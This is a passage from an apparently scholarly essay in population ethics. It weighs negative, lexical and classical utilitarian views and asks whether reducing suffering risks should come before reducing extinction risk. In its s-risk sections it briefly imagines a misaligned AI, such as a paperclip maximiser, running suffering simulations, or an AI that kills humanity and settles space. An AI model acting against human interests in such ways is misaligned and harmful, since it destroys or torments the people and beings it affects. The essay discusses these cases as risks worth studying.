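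Average views show how much this matters. In the earlier example with 1,000 lives at −10, adding ten lives of torment at −100 and the 10,000 barely good lives brings the average to about −0.1. Adding ten excellent lives instead brings it only to about −8.9, so the average view favours the option with torment. Spears and Budolfson prove that a large family of theories has implications of this kind. They also prove a result about theories outside that family, using the extended conclusion, in which tiny gains to existing people can compensate for the torment. They conclude that the Very Repugnant Conclusion cannot help us choose between theories if an unaffected background population makes no difference to how repugnant a choice is.

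The 2021 proofs assume continuity, which excludes lexical views. The 2018 paper covers more kinds of theory and argues that lexical views are still vulnerable because they have to aggregate across people. Ajantaival replies that this argument overlooks views that give priority to preventing extreme suffering. Minimalist views avoid the original conclusion, but he accepts that they face counterparts of the extended version. On a minimalist view that adds up mild and severe suffering, creating hellish lives is an improvement if it slightly reduces the suffering of each person in a large enough population. On a lexical minimalist view, creating any number of lives of barely bearable suffering is an improvement if it results in fewer instances of unbearable suffering.

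Ajantaival considers these implications less repugnant because the compensating changes at least relieve someone, and because minimalist views do not allow replacing the lives involved with rollercoaster lives, in which bliss narrowly outweighs agony. He adds that the corresponding offsetting views have worse implications and also share each of these. For example, classical utilitarianism also implies that enough tiny reductions in suffering can justify a hell.

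This is a good answer to the claim that all theories are equally repugnant, but the comparison depends on what Ajantaival counts as repugnant. He leaves out the failure to create excellent lives because he finds nothing repugnant in it. Classical utilitarians think the absence of a whole world of such lives would be a terrible loss. If that loss counts, minimalist views have repugnant implications of their own.

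### Counterexamples to negative utilitarianism

The comparison between a near-perfect paradise and a small hell relies on this drawback. Vinding's first reply, in the earlier Center for Reducing Suffering essay, is that critics often use a pinprick as the slight bad in each life, and a pinprick need not make a blissful person's overall experience negative even for a moment. The negative utilitarian's choice is somewhat less absurd if we replace the pinprick with a moment that is bad overall.

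Gustafsson (2022) offers a harder case, "Bliss versus Torture", in *Against negative utilitarianism*. The same people exist in both outcomes and live equally long. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up pains must choose the outcome with torture once the population exceeds a trillion.

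Everyone exists in both outcomes, so it doesn't help to say that there is nothing wrong with not creating happy people. Giving suffering more weight than happiness doesn't help either, because the outcome with bliss contains less torture. That outcome is also more equal and, on most accounts of welfare, better for every person. Gustafsson argues that classical utilitarianism faces no analogous case.

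Vinding, replying for the Center for Reducing Suffering, first notes that lexical negative utilitarians choose the bliss, because no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. He suggests that classical utilitarians reach the right answer by accident. Without the bliss, the choice is between a minor pain for everyone and a century of torture for one person. With enough people, a classical utilitarian chooses the torture too.

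He then constructs analogous cases. In one, "Torture for Micro Pleasures", everyone could have a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. In the alternative, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. With enough people, classical utilitarianism favours the torture. Gustafsson replies that pleasures of the right intensity would outweigh the pains, and that readers who disagree are imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this reply assumes the point in dispute and ignores the tortured person.

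"Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures" is a more extreme case. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century. In the other, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny pleasure. A classical utilitarian must choose the second if the population is large enough, because the tiny pleasures together outweigh the one uncompensated century of torture.

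The two cases still differ, because by the classical utilitarian's own measure of welfare, everyone but one person gains from this choice, whereas in Gustafsson's case the negative utilitarian seems to make everyone worse off. But negative utilitarians measure welfare differently. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists regard a life without pain as better than one with bliss and a pinprick. And if most people would refuse fifty years of torture for fifty years of bliss and a tiny pleasure, then in their view the classical utilitarian makes everyone worse off. Vinding's case therefore undermines Gustafsson's claim that there is no analogue. It does not make choosing the torture in "Bliss versus Torture" any easier to accept, which is why Vinding relies on the lexical version.

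### The price of a lexical view

Gustafsson also has a counterexample to lexical views, which have to distinguish suffering that takes priority from suffering that does not. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. On a lexical view with a sharp threshold, the second outcome is better, however many people there are.

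Vinding answers in part that there could be a real boundary between discomfort and genuine pain. He adds that classical utilitarians also draw a sharp line, because for them a barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. But that line separates something bad from something that isn't bad at all, while Gustafsson's case depends on a tiny difference between two bad things.

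Vinding's preferred answer is that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp boundary between them. This avoids naming an implausible threshold, but it does not settle what happens in a series of pains that runs from torture to mild pain, each slightly milder than the one before. If enough of each milder pain were always at least as bad as the pain before it, then by transitivity enough mild pains would be as bad as torture. A lexical view therefore has to reject this premise for at least one step in the series. Its defender can say that it is vague which step fails, or that some neighbouring pains are not precisely comparable.

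Low and high thresholds both cause problems. If the threshold is low enough for a broken hip to cross it, the view is close to negative utilitarianism in practice. If only the worst torture crosses it, the view implies that preventing a little torture justifies almost any amount of slightly lesser suffering. A critic of Bergman's 2025 essay illustrated this with seventy years of suffering beyond the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. Bergman's ranking seems to imply that it would be better to shorten the torture by one hour, even if all two trillion later lives became lives of suffering just below the threshold.

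Bergman called this an important point and considered several answers. One was that suffering that happiness can offset might feel radically different from suffering that it cannot, which would make "just below" misleading. He also proposed that the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, which avoids a sudden jump. But then some suffering below the threshold would take more happy lives to offset than there are atoms in the universe, and suffering beyond the threshold would still outrank any amount of suffering below it.

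Risk makes the problem more practical. Suppose we could either spare a trillion people a lifetime of suffering just below the threshold, or reduce by one in a trillion the probability that one person suffers beyond it. If reducing the expected amount of the worst suffering always takes priority, we must choose the second. Almost everything we do changes such probabilities slightly, so lesser goods and harms would hardly ever affect a decision. A lexical theorist could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but a long series of risks that each fall below it can make torture almost certain. Classical utilitarians who maximise expected value also let tiny probabilities dominate, but only when the stakes are enormous, whereas one person's torment is enough on this lexical view.

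## Whether preventing s-risks should come before preventing extinction

A person can reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion and still devote a career to preventing human extinction. To turn the thought experiment into a reason for working on s-risks instead, suffering-focused writers need a longer argument:

1. Some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can offset it.
2. A vast future would probably contain a great deal of this suffering.
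3. It is therefore unclear whether humanity's survival would make the future better.
4. Effort therefore does more good if it goes into reducing s-risks than into reducing extinction risk.

Rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion does not establish even the first claim. Someone who accepts Thornley's Lexical Totalism, for example, avoids the conclusion but could still welcome a huge, mostly wonderful future, because enough excellent lives would outweigh the torment in it.

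### The Astronomical Atrocity Problem

Vinding asks us to picture a civilisation in which a small minority live in extreme and unrelenting suffering. In a large enough civilisation, that minority could number in the trillions. He asks whether any amount of good elsewhere could outweigh their suffering, a question he calls the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". He complains that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* discusses the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion at length but never asks whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones.

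Suppose a future contains 10¹⁵ lives at +50 and 10¹² lives at −1,000. The happy lives add up to 5 × 10¹⁶ and the lives of torment to −10¹⁵, so there is fifty times as much happiness as suffering. Under classical utilitarianism, this future is extremely good. On a lexical view on which no amount of happiness can offset torment, it is worse than an empty universe, even though 99.9% of its inhabitants are happy. If suffering is multiplied by a fixed weight, the future is good when the weight is below 50 and bad when it is above. The table keeps the happy lives constant and varies the number of lives in torment.

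| Lives in torment | Classical utilitarianism | Suffering weighted 10 times | Suffering weighted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | +4.9 × 10¹⁶ | +4 × 10¹⁶ | −5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹³ | +4 × 10¹⁶ | −5 × 10¹⁶ | −9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁴ | −5 × 10¹⁶ | −9.5 × 10¹⁷ | −9.95 × 10¹⁸ |

Someone who weights suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness still has to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because no fixed weight avoids it. Yet that person thinks all three of these futures are bad. A view can therefore count against a large future even if it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Forecasts also matter, because even a classical utilitarian thinks the future is bad once more than 5 × 10¹³ lives, just under 5% of the population, are in torment.

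Nobody knows how much torment a large future would contain, but there are reasons to expect some. In a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Max Daniel argued that suffering on a cosmic scale would not require sadism. People might create vast numbers of sentient AI systems that suffer but cannot tell anyone. An AI with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, might run simulations that contain sentient minds, or use worker programs that learn through pain. Conflict between powerful agents could also cause suffering that none of them wants. Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, though he gave no figures for either.

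DiGiovanni, who proposed the Perfection Dominance Principle, also uses history to argue that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. These arguments make some astronomical suffering plausible, which is enough to worry someone with a lexical view. But they don't show that the suffering would reach the few per cent at which a classical utilitarian would change sides in the example.

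### What would happen without humanity

A future with humanity could be bad and still be better than a future without it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this could be true even under negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarians should want to kill everyone painlessly, since that would prevent all further human suffering. Mogensen replies that the objection leaves out other animals. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of all sentient life, but human extinction alone might leave most of the world's suffering in place. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to wipe out species distantly related to humans.

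A more popular view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding miserable lives makes the world worse, while adding happy lives makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, because future generations would include some miserable people and the happy ones would add no value to offset them. Mogensen replies that this reasoning assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall, which defenders of the asymmetry have reason to deny. Suppose one person exists with a welfare of 5. On the asymmetry, adding a second person at 1 does not make things worse. Having both at 4 is better than having one at 5 and the other at 1, because total welfare is higher and equally shared. So having both at 4 is no worse than having the first person alone at 5, even though the first person loses a unit of welfare and adding the second is neutral. Adding happy people can offset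 the badness of a miserable life in the same way. But it can also offset goods, so the asymmetry may not favour survival either.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the case for preventing extinction. They assume that welfare adds up across individuals and that most of what matters lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space. When they extrapolate from today's world, they get no clear answer about whether those futures would be good. In their model, space settlement is good if they weight animals by number of neurons, but bad if they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

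They rely more on what future agents will want. Some might share the values we would have after careful reflection, and would spend enormous resources on creating what we care about. Others might want things we consider neutral. Very few would want exactly what we most abhor. Good futures should therefore contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, unless pursuing other goals causes severe harm as a side effect, as it does in factory farming. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that future values will stay close to ours. Moral views that agree today may diverge as technology lets people optimise for very specific goals. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who values satisfied preferences would not want.

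DiGiovanni adds that good futures may be harder to produce than bad ones. Many people believe that a valuable life needs several things at once, such as joy, knowledge and real relationships. Intense pain, however, is very bad on its own. Someone who holds this view could conclude that most futures are bad, even without giving suffering special priority, because most futures contain plenty of pain but rarely the full combination of goods.

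Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that human settlement of space is bad on strongly suffering-focused views. They offer people with such views two further reasons to want humanity to survive. If we die out, another species or an extraterrestrial civilisation might settle the same region and treat its inhabitants worse than we would. The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve.

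DiGiovanni turns the point about other civilisations into a test. Let *p* be the probability that others settle space if we die out, and suppose their settlement would be *x* times as bad as ours. Our survival is the lesser evil only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is one in ten, their settlement must be more than ten times as bad as ours. He thinks this test is slightly too favourable to survival, because a new species on Earth might need millions of years to reach our level of technology and aliens might need billions, so they would have less of the universe left to settle.

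The test is hard to pass on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, in which an alien future has a worse ratio of good to bad than ours, but perhaps less good and bad altogether. Suppose our future contains fifty times as much good as bad, as in the example above, and the aliens' only twenty-five times as much. If the two futures contain the same overall amount of good and bad, the aliens' contains about twice as much bad, so *p* would have to exceed about 51%. If the aliens' future contains only half as much overall, it contains slightly less bad than ours, and the test fails whatever *p* is. Nobody has evidence that could determine any of these numbers precisely.

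The argument about relieving existing suffering depends on numbers that Brauner and Grosse-Holz call "wild guesses". They assume a 20% probability that the universe is already full of beings we would care about, and that in this case a quarter of altruistic effort would go into relieving their suffering. They also assume that future agents put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into anti-altruistic ones, which are directly opposed to what we would value on reflection. From these assumptions, they expect humanity to relieve suffering worth about 5% of altruistic effort and to create suffering worth 2.5%.

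DiGiovanni accepts the other figures but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, because agents who call themselves altruistic may want to spread life and so multiply suffering. At 10 to 1, relief falls to 4.5% and new suffering rises to 10%. The two are equal at 21 to 1. His figure is also a guess, so the calculation shows only that whether relief exceeds new suffering depends on a number nobody can measure.

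Wild animals raise a similar problem. DiGiovanni considers helping them one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, since only humans could deliberately make their lives less terrible. But he also notes that humans might spread wildlife, or simulations of it, to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of spreading it to a million Earth-sized planets would add as much wildlife in expectation as Earth has, though that probability is another guess.

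Extinction caused by AI is a special case. An AI that killed humanity would probably settle space itself, so *p* would be close to 1 and the question would be whether its settlement would be worse than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would be worse on nearly all moral views, and conclude that work to align AI with human values is probably good even for pessimists. DiGiovanni very tentatively disagrees, because he thinks a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Lukas Gloor, another suffering-focused writer, considers efforts against extinction unpromising for people mainly concerned with preventing the worst outcomes, but he makes an exception for AI alignment. Rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether to support AI alignment, one of the main kinds of work on extinction risk.

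### Moral uncertainty

Few people are certain about population ethics, and one common proposal for handling this uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means weighing each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, then tends to determine the best choice when the future is large. The value that the total view assigns to space settlements grows without limit as their number grows. The rival theories that Greaves and Ord considered oppose settlement by a limited amount, so the total view eventually outweighs them even if it is unlikely to be true.

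DiGiovanni replies that many suffering-focused views are total views too. On these views, each additional life of torment is as bad as the last, so the objection to a growing civilisation also grows without limit. Suppose someone is unsure whether to accept classical utilitarianism or a view that gives suffering 100 times the weight, and imagine *n* copies of the future with 10¹² lives in torment. Survival is then a gain of 4.9 × 10¹⁶ × *n* under classical utilitarianism and a loss of 5 × 10¹⁶ × *n* under the weighted view. Both amounts grow in proportion to *n*, so a larger *n* favours neither view, and survival is bad in expectation if the weighted view is more than about 49.5% likely.

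However, this figure assumes that the two views value happiness equally and differ only on how bad suffering is. If they instead give suffering the same weight, and the weighted view counts happiness at a hundredth of its usual value, the loss is only 5 × 10¹⁴ × *n*. The weighted view must then be about 99% likely before survival looks bad. There is no agreed way to choose between these scales. A method that gave lexical views infinite stakes would also let them override all other views, however unlikely they were. DiGiovanni rejects that result and compares it to letting any belief in absolute moral prohibitions override everything else. Moral uncertainty can weaken a confident case for or against survival, but the size of the future does not settle which case is right.

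One argument for preventing extinction first is that wiser descendants could then decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth something, but not much, because only well-meaning descendants would refrain for moral reasons. In an example with invented numbers, they suppose that we are equally likely, on reflection, to accept a view focused on preventing the bad or a more balanced one, and that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. On the first view, settlement is worth −10 under good agents and −100 under indifferent ones. Good agents would refuse to settle, turning −10 into 0, but the −100 would remain, so the option would prevent only the smaller harm.

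### Why these writers oppose raising extinction risk

DiGiovanni argues that even if a future with humanity is bad in expectation, it doesn't follow that people should try to bring about extinction, partly because trying could make the future worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that most catastrophes that could kill everyone are far more likely to leave survivors. The survivors might develop dangerous technology amid war and scarcity, with less cooperation and worse values, which would increase the risk of astronomical suffering.

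DiGiovanni also argues that violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and that altruists should cooperate with people who hold other values. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against violence. Most moral theories condemn killing people for reasons unrelated to the value of the distant future. A consequentialist who was certain of a lexical view could not rely on those theories, but would still have to take the danger of a failed attempt seriously. Brian Tomasik, the suffering-focused writer who ran the 2015 poll, no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks unrelated to AI, and advises negative utilitarians to work on projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

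Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, gives reasons for caution that do not depend on adding up welfare. Exposing people to a risk of great harm is especially hard to justify when they haven't consented and someone else benefits. We might drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but not to give someone a more intense pleasure. Knutsson objects to large-scale space settlement on these grounds, since the people who would suffer if it went wrong would probably not be those who would flourish if it went well. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

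This argument is stronger against settling space to create happy lives than against preventing a pandemic, because preventing a pandemic also saves people alive today from illness and death. Knutsson counts those deaths as disasters in their own right. He also suggests that failing to create someone may not impose a risk on anybody in the morally relevant sense. Classical utilitarians would reject that distinction because they count the absence of a happy life as a loss, whatever its cause.

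### Choosing what to work on

The Sentience Institute notes that prioritizing extinction risk assumes that survival and space settlement are highly positive in expectation, so showing that their expected value is merely positive would not be enough. S-risks also do not take priority simply because they are the worst possible outcomes. Daniel rejected that argument in the Foundational Research Institute's talk, since the best use of effort also depends on how likely a risk is, how easily we can reduce it and how many people are already trying.

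A classical utilitarian might therefore work on s-risks without accepting that some suffering is too bad for happiness to offset. In the future with 10¹² lives in torment, preventing all the torment would add 10¹⁵ units, about 2% of the value of survival. If humanity is very likely to survive anyway, that is worth as much as raising the probability of survival by two percentage points. If suffering counts ten times as much, preventing the torment is worth 25 points. At a weight of 25, it is worth as much as the difference between certain extinction and certain survival, although the future as a whole is still good. So reducing s-risks can become the priority at weights well below those that make survival bad.

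In 2017 Daniel thought work to prevent s-risks was at least somewhat tractable and badly neglected. As far as he knew, his institute was then the only organisation in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, with an explicit focus on s-risks. He pointed out that some AI safety work reduces both kinds of risk, and that international cooperation might prevent the conflicts that lead to s-risks. By contrast, disaster shelters and pandemic prevention may make survival more likely but do little to change how well the future goes if we survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about indirect benefits, arguing that averting lesser catastrophes and promoting peace can also improve the long-term future. DiGiovanni replies that anyone who mainly wants those benefits should usually pursue them directly.

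More recent work treats the choice less as a contest between two causes. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on "existential choices", about whether to reduce the chance of extinction or increase the value of futures in which we survive. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving those futures may be at least as important as securing survival. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which we survive are on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%). Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. These figures are illustrative but close to his own views. They measure only the size of each problem, and he thinks improving the future is probably harder than securing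 survival.

S-risk reduction is one way to improve futures in which we survive, and MacAskill accepts that it could be the top priority on some values. After allowing for moral uncertainty, his draft estimate is that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness, well below the weight of 50 at which the example's future becomes bad. He suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better usually matters more than preventing s-risks, partly because he expects missed opportunities to create good to be more common than the creation of bad. He also says that many people focused on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" because the risks are so hard to reduce. At a weight of ten, preventing the example's torment would still be worth as much as a 25-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, so his argument relies heavily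 on the practical difficulty of reducing s-risks.
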